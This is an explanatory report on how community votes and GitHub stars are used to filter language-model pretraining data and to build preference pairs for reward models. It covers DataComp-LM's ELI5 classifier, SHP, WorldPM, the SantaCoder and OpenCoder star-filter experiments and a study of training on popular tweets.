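A developer can use these votes without handling Reddit data. The simplest way is to download pages that the classifier has already selected, as the Allen Institute did for most of OLMo 2's training text. Another is to run the trained classifier on new pages. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) did this at IBM in *GneissWeb*, reducing a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion. They combined the DataComp-LM classifier with one of their own and with checks on readability and other features. They trained their own classifier on machine-written textbooks and articles and on pages that a language model had rated as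 educational.

They wanted several filters because a single strict one leaves too little text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had the same concern in *Nemotron-CC*. They estimate that DataComp-LM's approach and FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of pages selected for educational value, each remove about 90% of the data, and they combined several classifiers to keep more. A page can then make up for a low score from one classifier with a high score from another, so ELI5 votes have less influence than they would alone.

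For Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a new classifier modeled on DataComp-LM's. They kept OpenHermes and ELI5 among the positive examples and added two collections of chatbot conversations. The ELI5 collection they cite dates from 2019, so Reddit votes from the 2010s helped sort web pages for a model released in late 2025.

GPT-3's filter only kept or dropped each page. Ettinger and colleagues also used their classifier's score to decide how often the model would train on each page. They divided their web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 levels by score, then chose how many times to repeat the pages in each of the 480 groups, up to a limit of seven. In an example they give, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each. Web pages account for 76% of the final mix, so the score affects most of the training data.

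The older filter, DataComp-LM's ELI5-based classifier, also indirectly influenced how much text Dolma 3 takes from each topic, such as science or politics. Ettinger and colleagues ran their first experiments on these proportions before their own web pages were ready, so they used pages that the classifier had selected and expected the best proportions to carry over.

Other developers have tested the recipe without necessarily adopting it. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes trials of a classifier that used OpenHermes and ELI5 as positive examples, and of an alternative that used the highest-scoring part of the project's own data. For *GAPERON* (2025), a set of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues had a language model rate 500,000 documents for accuracy, clarity and other qualities, and trained their classifier on those ratings.

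Reflection moved away from ELI5 votes for Beam after testing the DataComp-LM classifier on a small set of pages that its staff had labeled good or bad by hand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the classifier's AUC as 0.65, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and Reflection's own classifier, trained on a language model's judgments, reached 0.91. The test was deliberately hard, with cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, and agreement with human judgment doesn't guarantee a better model. So Reflection also trained models on English web text ranked by each classifier. It would have needed about 1.35 times as much computing power with the DataComp-LM classifier to match the results from its own.

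All of these examples come from developers who publish their methods, and the largest companies mostly don't. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. In 2025, Emami Gohari and colleagues reported that the training data for Llama 3 and Mixtral was still unavailable and that there was little information on how Meta and Mistral had prepared it. Godey and colleagues wrote the same year that ChatGPT's training data remained closed. OpenAI described its use of Reddit votes for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but these accounts don't show whether its current models, or those of its main competitors, still depend on votes.

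## How are votes turned into preference data?

A preference pair made from votes compares two answers to the same question. This avoids a problem with fixed thresholds, where a dull comment in a busy community can outscore a good one in a quiet community. Answers posted early still have an advantage, and developers have dealt with that in very different ways or not at all.

### From pairs to rewards

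The number that a reward model gives an answer is called its reward. Because vote counts from different threads aren't comparable, developers usually train the model on pairs instead of asking it to predict the counts. They use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here x is the question, A and B are the answers, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their rewards, and e is about 2.718. P is the probability that people prefer A, and it depends only on the difference between the rewards. P is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 95% if A's is higher by 3.

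For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) = log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, preferred)))

where the logarithm is the natural one. The loss is close to zero if the model already gives the preferred answer a much higher reward, and large if it has the two the wrong way round.

Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training models with human feedback, warns in *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book that a reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to a single number.

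### Preference model pretraining

Paid comparisons are expensive, so collections of them tend to be small. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether public votes could prepare a model to learn from fewer comparisons. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and the final training on a small set of comparisons.

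Most of their pairs came from Stack Exchange, where the person who asks a question can also mark one answer as accepted. They gave each answer the score

score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

and gave −1 to any answer with a negative vote count. They then picked two answers with different scores from each question, which produced 5.8 million training pairs.

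Because of the logarithm, a few extra votes matter much more to an answer with few votes than to one with many. Answers with 100 and 120 votes both score 7, so they can't form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them. Acceptance counts for about as much as doubling the votes, so an accepted answer with 6 votes scores 4 and beats an unaccepted one with 10 votes, which scores 3. This gives extra weight to the asker, the one person who probably tried the advice, though the asker may have accepted it before a better answer arrived.

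For Reddit, Askell and colleagues chose subreddits they considered high quality, such as r/askscience and r/AskHistorians. They paired threads that were identical except for the last comment, and labeled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. This gave them 1.1 million pairs. They didn't correct for when people had posted. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia and didn't involve votes. Each pair contained a section of an article before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism.

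The extra stage helped most when the final training set was small. Askell and colleagues tested it on summaries that paid workers had ranked, on choosing the most sensible ending to a description, and on moral judgments. With 500 pairs for the final training, the stage clearly improved average accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

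"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" compares two ways to train a preference model on pairs of ranked answers. The first trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked answer. The second attaches the word "good" or "bad" to each answer, and trains the model to prefer "good" on the higher-ranked answer and "bad" on the lower-ranked one. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models trained the second way were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. The paper's explanation is that a model that has learned Stack Exchange's ranking must unlearn part of it when the next dataset ranks answers differently.

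Training on the preference loss alone also transferred poorly. It helped at first, but with more final training data the model ended up worse than one that had skipped the stage. Askell and colleagues suspected that it had learned trivial features such as length. The problem went away when they also trained the model to predict the text of the winning answer, token by token. Predicting that text without comparisons did no better than skipping the stage, so the benefit came from combining the two.

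### Correcting for who posted first

A year earlier, Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft had tried to control for timing in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020). They trained a set of models called DialogRPT on Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012, comparing two replies only if they answered the same comment and appeared within an hour of each other. The winning reply had to lead by a minimum margin and could not have more downvotes than upvotes. This produced 40.7 million pairs based on votes. Other pairs, based on the number of replies or on how human a response was, brought the total to 133 million.

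An hour is still a long time in a new thread, so under Microsoft's rule the earlier reply could win because of its head start. The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset* (SHP; Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter rule, keeping a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. That comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. When the earlier comment is ahead, its lead may come from quality or from extra readers, and the scores can't show which.

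The invented bread thread shows the effect. Comment A appeared five minutes after the question and finished with 45 points, while the more useful comment B appeared the next morning and finished with 10. Suppose comment C appeared two hours after the question, suggested checking the yeast's expiry date, and finished with 90 points.

| Pair | Label from scores alone | Label under SHP's rule |
|---|---|---|
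| A (5 minutes, 45 points) and B (next morning, 10 points) | A is better | No label |
| A (5 minutes, 45 points) and C (2 hours, 90 points) | C is better | C is better |
| B (next morning, 10 points) and C (2 hours, 90 points) | C is better | No label |

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives A a reward of 0.5 and gives B and C 1.5 each. For the pair A and C, the formula gives C a 73% chance of winning, so the loss is 0.31. If a developer also kept the naive label for A and B, which makes A the winner, the formula would give A only a 27% chance, and the loss for that pair would be 1.31.

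Training widens the gap between the two rewards in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives the labeled winner. This value is 0.27 for the pair A and C and 0.73 for the naive label on A and B. The wrong label therefore has nearly three times the effect of the right one, because the model already scores B above A. SHP's rule removes that effect, but it doesn't teach the model that B is better than A, because a good answer that arrives too late to catch up can never win a pair.

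The rule also assumes that more time means more readers, which may not hold if an early downvote hid the older comment. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that Reddit users can see the scores as they vote, so a comment's lead may partly come from herding. They warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, English-speaking countries.

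SHP contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits where people ask questions, on subjects from baking to law. Ethayarajh and colleagues left out comments by moderators and by the person who asked. They required a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment. They found posts by starting from each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring ones and searching for similar posts, so the dataset overrepresents popular questions.

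### How large a lead is reliable?

A comment with 11 points may lead one with 10 because of a single voter. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore suggest training on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the score of the other. On r/AskCulinary, a cooking subreddit, they compared a model trained on such pairs, with at most five from any post, with a model trained on all the pairs. The first was more accurate on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5. Because they applied the score threshold and the five-pair limit together, the improvement may come partly from the limit, which stops a few long threads from dominating the data.

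A ratio is also an imperfect measure of certainty. Scores of 4 and 2 meet the suggested limit although they differ by only two votes, while 300 and 200 miss it despite a gap of a hundred. *VPO* (2024) describes a method for estimating the probability that one answer is better from both vote counts, so that training can treat a disputed pair differently from an obvious one. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) reports its best results on Stack Exchange with a training margin, the lead in reward that training aims for, of log₁₀(winner's votes / loser's votes). This margin is 1 for an answer with 100 votes against one with 10, and only 0.08 for 12 votes against 10.

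More recent evidence suggests that the gap in votes may not matter much on Stack Exchange. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the site for Qwen, Alibaba's language model team. They counted acceptance as one extra vote and included pairs with any difference in votes, regardless of which answer came first. In a smaller experiment, they trained separate models on pairs with gaps of 1 to 2 votes, 3 to 5, 6 to 10, and 11 or more. The models agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers 62.3% to 63.1% of the time. The model trained on the smallest gaps scored about 5 points lower than the others on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but slightly higher on RM-Bench, a similar test.

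This doesn't directly contradict the advice about SHP. Most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten votes, so a gap of two votes can be a large ratio, such as 3 to 1. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on judgments made by other people and by machines, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues tested theirs on more Reddit votes. A narrow lead may be hard to predict but still give some information about which answer is better.

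### What the reward models learn

A reward model trained on SHP can predict Reddit votes moderately well. Stanford NLP trained the 780-million-parameter *SteamSHP-Large* on SHP and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons between chatbot answers. The model picked the preferred answer 72% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 67% on r/AskBaking to 82% on r/AskSocialScience, though the second figure comes from fewer than 200 test pairs.

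Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that a model trained on one subreddit, such as one about cooking, will predict votes poorly on an unrelated one, such as one about cars. Wang and colleagues, however, found that a model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did about as well on general tests as one trained on the whole network. Both findings may be right, because predicting another community's votes requires knowing its tastes, while a general test mostly rewards clear and correct answers. The Stack Exchange model was also much larger than SteamSHP.

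Length explained only a small part of the votes in Microsoft's data. Choosing between two replies by length alone was right 53% of the time, compared with 68% for DialogRPT. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' models were right on 82% of Stack Exchange pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had, because they had already learned that longer answers usually do better. With more training, accuracy on the second group rose while accuracy on the first stayed about the same. Larger models relied less on length, and when picking the best of 256 chatbot answers, they chose shorter ones than smaller models did.

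The preference for length also appears outside public votes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, found that length was among the features that most influenced ratings. About 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed response at least once, while 7% asked for a shorter one.

Preferences about tone depend more on who votes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) describes a method for finding human-readable features, such as a joking tone, that explain the preferences in a dataset. Across seven datasets, Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users preferred jokes and informal answers, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM, another set of judgments about chatbot answers, disliked them. Training a model on both Reddit votes and HH-RLHF, as was done with SteamSHP, can therefore give it conflicting signals about jokes.

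An example that Stanford NLP published with SteamSHP illustrates Reddit users' taste. Someone who received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5 asks what to do with them. One answer suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities, and the other reads "Lime marmalade lol". The model picks the second. This is only one example, and the choice may be reasonable, since marmalade would use up a lot of limes.

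But Reddit users don't reward every kind of informality. Gao and colleagues found that replies with a link tended to get more votes, while replies containing "lol", "wow" or "awesome" tended to get fewer. A reply can express amusement without being funny. For replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), DialogRPT predicted a score of 0.17 for "Me too!" and 0.61 for an offer of a free textbook.

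Gao and colleagues also asked people to choose between machine-written replies, with five judges for each of 1,000 pairs. A combination of DialogRPT's predictions of votes and replies matched the judges' preferences only 63% of the time. Adding a model that estimates how human a reply sounds raised this to 79%. The first combination probably did worse because people wrote all the comments in the vote pairs, so the training data contained few of the mistakes that machines make. A reward model has to judge machine-written answers, and forum votes provide little training for that.

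### Votes compared with annotators and AI judges

Vote-based pairs are still publicly available for training reward models. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor to SHP, contains between one and ten million examples from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The strongest recent evidence on how such pairs compare with other labels comes from *WorldPM*, in which Wang and colleagues trained reward models on several kinds of data, starting from the same family of 7-billion-parameter language models.

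They used 800,000 vote pairs each from Reddit, Quora (a general question-and-answer site) and Stack Exchange. In separate runs, they used HelpSteer2, a small set labeled by trained annotators following written guidelines; UltraFeedback, a larger set labeled by the AI model GPT-4; and a large open collection from the RLHFlow project. The table shows the share of pairs on which each model agreed with visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. It also shows the share on which each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, averaged over five tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions.

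| Training data | Pairs | Matches Chatbot Arena visitors | Prefers the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 800,000 | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| Quora votes | 800,000 | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Stack Exchange votes | 800,000 | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (trained annotators) | 7,000 | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 100,000 | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| RLHFlow collection | 800,000 | 65.5% | 67.4% |

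Training on about 7,000 pairs from trained annotators worked roughly as well as training on 800,000 from Stack Exchange. The training settings differed between the vote runs and the others, so a one-point difference in results means little, but the settings can't easily explain a hundredfold difference in the number of pairs. Stack Exchange votes gave clearly better results than Reddit votes. This may be because voters are more accurate when they can test an answer, or because Stack Exchange has stricter moderation.

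Votes are more useful as preparation for other labels than as a replacement. Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on their 15 million vote pairs before training it on HelpSteer2. It preferred correct answers to mathematics problems 77% of the time, compared with 70% for a model trained without the votes. When the much larger RLHFlow collection replaced HelpSteer2, the gain shrank to about 4 points, from 79% to 83%. Askell and colleagues also found in 2021 that votes helped most where there were few other labels.

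Wang and colleagues also used the two kinds of reward model to train a chatbot, QwQ-32B. With vote pretraining, its score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on their internal coding test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, but only from 70.3 to 71.4 on open questions. Their comparison models had no extra training stage, so the gains could come from the votes or from training on 15 million more pairs of Stack Exchange answers.

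Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the votes by dropping every pair that an existing reward model ranked differently from the voters. This raised the rate at which the Quora model preferred correct answers from 57.7% to 62.9%, and the Stack Exchange model's rate from 62.1% to 64.1%. But they decided against relying on the method. They argue that it mainly teaches the new model to copy the old one's judgments, and that some of the dropped votes reflect real human preferences, not errors. Even so, the large improvement for Quora suggests that many of its votes favor incorrect answers.

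As the number of pairs built from votes grew, the models got better at spotting answers with deliberate errors, and the largest also got better at recognizing correct mathematics and code. The models did not improve at predicting the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4. This limits the value of collecting more votes, because developers can now often check mathematics and code automatically and need reward models mostly for matters of taste. For matters of taste, Wang and colleagues recommend better annotation methods over more pretraining data.

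## Does selecting text and code by popularity make better models?

Two research groups have trained code models with and without requiring a minimum number of GitHub stars for the training data, and in both cases the model trained with the minimum did worse. The strongest result in favor of popularity comes from web text, where a filter based partly on highly voted Reddit answers clearly improved a model. However, the experiment did not separate the effect of the votes from that of other data used alongside them.

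### Code from starred repositories

Earlier projects had filtered code by stars. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) from BigCode, an open research collaboration, tested whether popular repositories contain better code for training. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript files from The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code. One model used all 268 gigabytes, and another used only files from repositories with at least 5 stars.

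The star filter, with a threshold of 5, removed 69% of the pool and left about 83 gigabytes. Much of the removed code came from repositories with no stars, which held more than 40% of the files. Raising the threshold to 10 would have removed only another 5% of the data.

The researchers tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The model reads a description of a function and writes the code, and hidden tests check whether it works. The main measure was pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. To estimate it, the researchers collected 200 attempts at each problem and applied the standard formula

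pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of attempts, c is the number that pass, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A single success in 200 attempts gives a pass@100 of 50%, so the measure rewards a model that can solve a problem occasionally. In a separate test, called fill-in-the-middle, the model had to restore a line missing from a working function.

| Language | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@100 | Missing line restored exactly |
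|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 35% without the filter, 30% with it | 54% without, 49% with | 64% without, 54% with |
| JavaScript | 33% without, 30% with | 64% without, 59% with | 61% without, 57% with |
| Python | 36% without, 31% with | 67% without, 63% with | 42% without, 37% with |

Ben Allal and colleagues report drops of 3 to 6 points for pass@100 and 5 to 11 points for fill-in-the-middle. The published figures show drops of 3 to 5 and 4 to 10 points, probably because of rounding. The success rate on a single attempt also fell, for instance from 25% to 19% on the JavaScript version of MBPP. The losses are consistent, but all nine come from the same filtered model, so they aren't independent confirmations.

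The filtered model did slightly better at writing short descriptions of Python functions. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to the mix of languages, because Python made up 32% of the starred pool and 28% of the full one. This makes the other Python results stronger evidence against filtering by stars, since the filtered model wrote worse Python despite being trained on more of it.

### Was the starred pool simply too small?

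Both models trained on 118 billion tokens, but the filtered model had less than a third as much code, so it repeated files more often during training. This repetition could have hurt its performance even if the files were good.

If a token covers 3 to 3.5 characters of code on average, the full pool held roughly 77 to 89 billion tokens and the starred pool 24 to 28 billion, so the unfiltered model went through its pool about 1.3 to 1.5 times and the filtered model about 4.3 to 5 times. The assumed average is plausible, because Ben Allal and colleagues found that only about 5% of files had fewer than 2.5 to 2.9 characters per token, depending on the language.

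Four or five passes over the same data should not do much damage. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found diminishing returns after about four passes.

Ben Allal and colleagues raised the problem of size themselves, but argued that the amount of data couldn't be the only cause because the models' HumanEval scores had diverged early in training. By the estimate above, the filtered model would have finished its first pass after 20% to 24% of its training. Until then it would have trained on hardly any file twice, so any gap that opened before that point must come from what the files contained. Repetition could still have widened the gap later.

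The researchers concluded that the starred code was of lower quality for training, but an early gap could also mean that the starred files covered different subjects. HumanEval and MBPP test models on small, self-contained functions. Popular repositories may contain more pieces of large frameworks and fewer short exercises, in which case starred code could be well written and still prepare a model badly for these tests. This is a guess, because nobody compared the subjects of the two pools.

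The same study tested two other filters, one that removed near-duplicate files and one that removed files with very few or very many comments. Each cut the pool by about 20%, and most pass@100 scores stayed the same or rose slightly. A modest cut is therefore harmless if it removes the right files, but these results don't show what a cut of 69% would do. To test that, the researchers would have needed to train a third model on 83 gigabytes of randomly chosen code.

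### Lower loss, worse code

*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with two 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same 5-star threshold. The model trained on unfiltered code again did better on coding benchmarks. The filtered model, however, had a lower training loss, meaning it was better at predicting the next token of its own training text.

Huang and colleagues suggest that filtering by stars yields better code but too little variety. To check, they plotted the files' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar files close together. The starred files had a visibly different and narrower distribution. They also report finding a lot of well-structured code rich in algorithms, apparently among the files the filter had removed.

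The lower loss is weak evidence that the starred code was better. Each model's loss was measured on its own training text, and uniform text is easier to predict than varied text, whatever its quality. Seeing the same files repeatedly also lowers the loss, because the model begins to memorize them. A fair comparison would measure both models on the same code, taken from neither pool.

Loss of variety could reasonably explain the worse benchmark results, but this experiment doesn't isolate its effect either because, like the SantaCoder test, it didn't include a model trained on a random subset of the same size. Both groups also trained small models and tested a single threshold, so it is unclear whether a minimum of 1 star would be harmless or whether larger models would react differently.

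Researchers have since trained models on popular tweets, but nobody appears to have published a newer test of a star threshold. Stars remain in use for narrower purposes. Huang and colleagues still used them to choose which copy of a duplicated file to keep. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a collection of programming tasks in less common languages, draws only on repositories with at least 10 stars. Its developers also check each task by running the code, so they can use stars to narrow the search without relying on them to guarantee quality.

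### The classifier based on popular answers

The best evidence for votes comes from the *DataComp-LM* experiments of 2024, which produced the ELI5 classifier that several later projects reused. The team built its positive examples from Reddit in a few steps:

1. They took a question from ELI5 and attached the answer with the highest karma. If two answers tied, they used the longer one.
2. They kept the pair only if the question had a score of at least 0, the answer had a score of at least 5 and the thread had at least three comments.
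3. They combined about 100,000 of these pairs with 100,000 machine-written examples from OpenHermes 2.5.

They then trained the classifier to distinguish these 200,000 examples from 200,000 random web pages. The classifier used the words on each page and pairs of neighboring words. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages, all of which had already passed a set of cleaning rules and a check for duplicates.

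To see how much the choice of examples mattered, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on pages selected by different classifiers, using 138 billion tokens for each model. The table shows each model's average score on 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. It also shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%.

| Positive examples for the classifier | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
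|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and top ELI5 answers | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, similar to GPT-3's mix | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The ELI5 mixture was the only choice that scored higher on the 22 tasks than using no classifier. Its advantage grew with better training settings. The average then rose from 39.7 without the classifier to 44.1 with it, and MMLU accuracy rose from 25.5% to 38.3%.

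These results are more reliable than those of the star tests because the models probably trained on little repeated data. The team's complete pipeline keeps about 1.6% of the raw crawl. At that rate, the pool assigned to models of this size would yield about 124 billion tokens, nearly enough to train a model without repeating any.

Reddit votes also selected the pages in OpenWebText2, but the classifier trained on those pages gave the worst average in the table, 3.6 points below using no classifier. Because one set of examples chosen by votes helped produce the best result and another produced the worst, these results do not show that votes select good training examples in general.

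The gain from the ELI5 mixture may have causes other than votes. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes, which involved no votes, and the comparison included no classifier trained on either half alone. Both halves consist largely of questions or instructions followed by answers, and most of the 22 tasks involve answering questions. The classifier may therefore have helped by finding pages that explain things.

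Even a classifier trained only on top ELI5 answers would not show whether upvotes help select better training data, since the subreddit's rules and subject matter also shape its answers. A better test would train two classifiers on the same threads, one using the most upvoted answer to each question and the other using a randomly chosen answer. If the data they selected produced equally good models, the votes would have added nothing. That outcome seems quite likely, because a classifier that uses only words and word pairs will barely distinguish a good explanation of why the sky is blue from a mediocre one.

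The same team also tested links from other websites as a measure of popularity. They used PageRank, which ranks a site highly when many other highly ranked sites link to it. The team sorted pages into five groups by PageRank and trained a smaller model on each. The five models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, and a model trained on a random sample from all the groups scored 27.8.

The most linked pages and the least linked pages both did worse than the mixture, as one would expect if variety matters more than popularity. But the differences are small, and if the six scores differed only by chance, the random sample would come first one time in six.

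### When stricter filtering stops helping

If popularity is only a proxy for useful text, filtering more strictly for it should eventually make models worse. Gao tested this in 2021 by adjusting his OpenWebText2-based filter to discard from 41% to 93% of Common Crawl.

Gao's design avoided the main weakness of the star experiments, in which a stricter filter left a smaller pool of training data. When a filter was stricter, Gao processed more of the crawl to reach the same 40 gigabytes of text. Every model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained for the same number of steps.

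As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. On almost every task, the model trained on the most strictly filtered data was not the best. The turning point varied by task. Accuracy dropped suddenly on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and showed no clear trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Some other tasks were too hard for the models to be informative.

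Gao attributes the decline to the regressional form of Goodhart's law, arguing that the strictest filters favor pages that only superficially resemble good ones. The loss of text resembling books and medical abstracts supports this explanation.

However, the experiment uses karma as a proxy for quality, and resemblance to high-karma pages as a proxy for karma. Either proxy could have caused the decline, so it doesn't prove that the votes themselves were misleading. Gao's error margins also account only for the limited number of test questions, not for chance differences between training runs.

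*DataComp-LM* reported the opposite pattern with its ELI5 mixture. The average score rose from 38.7 with the top 20% of pages to 39.8 with the top 15% and 41.0 with the top 10%. Earlier steps had already removed most of the crawl, so this filtering was much stricter than any of Gao's. Strictness alone therefore can't explain why his models got worse. The choice of positive examples probably matters more, and Gao used OpenWebText2, the set that performed worst in the later comparison.

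More recent work suggests the best amount of filtering also depends on the available computing power. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, one of which followed the *DataComp-LM* recipe, including its classifier, and kept 2.1% of the sample. They trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, then measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text.

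The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when computing power was low, but the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Models of that size even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. A large model may still learn something from such pages, because a shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "capital".

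Filters still have some use today. For the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on unfiltered text may overtake training on text cleaned by a standard set of rules at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 90 million times as many as in the largest standard *DataComp-LM* training run. Their setup also puts strict filters at a disadvantage, because a filter that keeps 2.1% of the sample leaves only 14 million tokens, which a model must read 100 times to train on 1.4 billion.

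These results change how to read the earlier ones. A filter that helps a small model on a limited training budget may mainly be reducing the training time it needs, and the same filter could limit a larger model that is trained long enough to learn from all the data.

### What a fair test would need

To test whether popularity itself improves training data, researchers would have to hold several other factors constant. For the SantaCoder experiment, that would mean training on each of four pools for 118 billion tokens. The numbers of passes over the pools are estimates that assume 3 to 3.5 characters per token.

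| Training pool | Size | Passes over the pool |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 268 GB | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Random files | 83 GB | 4.3 to 5 |
| Random files with the same languages and topics as the starred ones | 83 GB | 4.3 to 5 |
| Files from repositories with at least 5 stars | 83 GB | 4.3 to 5 |

Each row changes one thing from the row above it: the size of the pool, then its subject matter, then its popularity. The total change in a model's score is the sum of the three steps:

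total change = effect of size + effect of topics + effect of popularity

Ben Allal and colleagues trained models only on the first and last pools, so they could measure only the combined effect, a loss of 4 points on the Python version of MBPP. Their experiment doesn't rule out that popularity helped. To take invented numbers, the smaller pool could have lowered the score by 3 points and the change of topics by another 3, while popularity raised it by 2.

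Topics need to be matched because a filter can change a pool's topics as well as its quality. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* reports that the pages kept by the *DataComp-LM* classifier contained much less code than pages chosen for variety. Adding a separate code dataset did not fully make up for this. In one comparison that included such a dataset, the classifier's pages gave the best accuracy on general tests, at 50.5% compared with 48.8% for random pages. But the model trained on the varied pages was about 1% better at predicting code, so either test alone would have led to a misleading conclusion about the filter.

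The topics of the selected files can have a large effect on test scores. In an experiment in *UltraData-Code* (2026), models continued their pretraining on 10 billion tokens of Python. Those trained on files chosen for their relevance to algorithms scored 13 percentage points higher on HumanEval, MBPP and harder versions of both than those trained on files chosen by a quality score. The comparison was uneven, because 92% of the files already passed the quality threshold and selecting by quality changed very little. Still, a filter that happened to favor algorithms could produce high scores on these tests even if it was poor at identifying good code. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which chose code by its measured effect on a model, likewise found that different programming tasks call for different training data.

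Researchers can also match random files to starred ones too closely. If they chose random files with the same number of comments, amount of testing and clarity as the starred ones, they would remove the differences that stars are supposed to indicate. It is safer to match on programming language and broad topic, such as web pages or data analysis.

Human judgments of data quality are not a substitute for training models on the data. In *DataComp-LM*, 16 AI students and professors judged whether 499 web pages would be useful for training. The ratings of a prompted language model matched their judgments well, with an AUC of about 0.82, compared with roughly 0.73 for both the best and the worst of the paper's word-based classifiers. But training on the pages it selected produced a worse model, with an average score of about 28.5, compared with more than 31 for several of the classifiers.

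A fair test should also repeat each training run, since two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. The *DataComp-LM* team says it could not explore this variation sufficiently. Cost should no longer prevent repeated runs for the star filter, because each SantaCoder test run took about three days on 96 graphics processors of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017.

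## What does a model learn from the most popular posts?

Further training on short, popular tweets made one chatbot model worse at reasoning and at finding information in long texts, and more willing to follow harmful instructions. The tweets' popularity caused some of this damage independently of their length. But training the same model on ordinary web pages lowered its reasoning accuracy by about half as much, so a good part of that loss probably came from the extra training itself.

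The experiment is from *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025), named after the slang term for what trivial online content supposedly does to people. It used continual pretraining on already finished models, whereas the star experiments trained code models from scratch. Xing and colleagues revised the paper in October 2026, adding a comparison group and several controls, and some of the best-known figures changed.

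### How they chose the tweets

Xing and colleagues took public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and defined a tweet's popularity as its total likes, retweets, replies and quotes. They called a tweet "junk" if it was shorter than 30 tokens and had a popularity above 500, which put it in the top 3%. They included length because marketing research had found that shorter tweets attract more engagement.

The control set contained tweets longer than 100 tokens that nobody had reacted to. In the 2025 version, control tweets could have a popularity of up to 500. The control set had only 1.22 million tokens, so the researchers cut the popular set to match. GPT-3 trained on about 250,000 times as much text as each set contained.

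They tested Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion. Each model trained on the tweets three times, then on 5,000 instructions with example answers, because continual pretraining can damage a chatbot's ability to follow instructions. The version of Llama used for comparison was not trained on the tweets but received the same instruction training.

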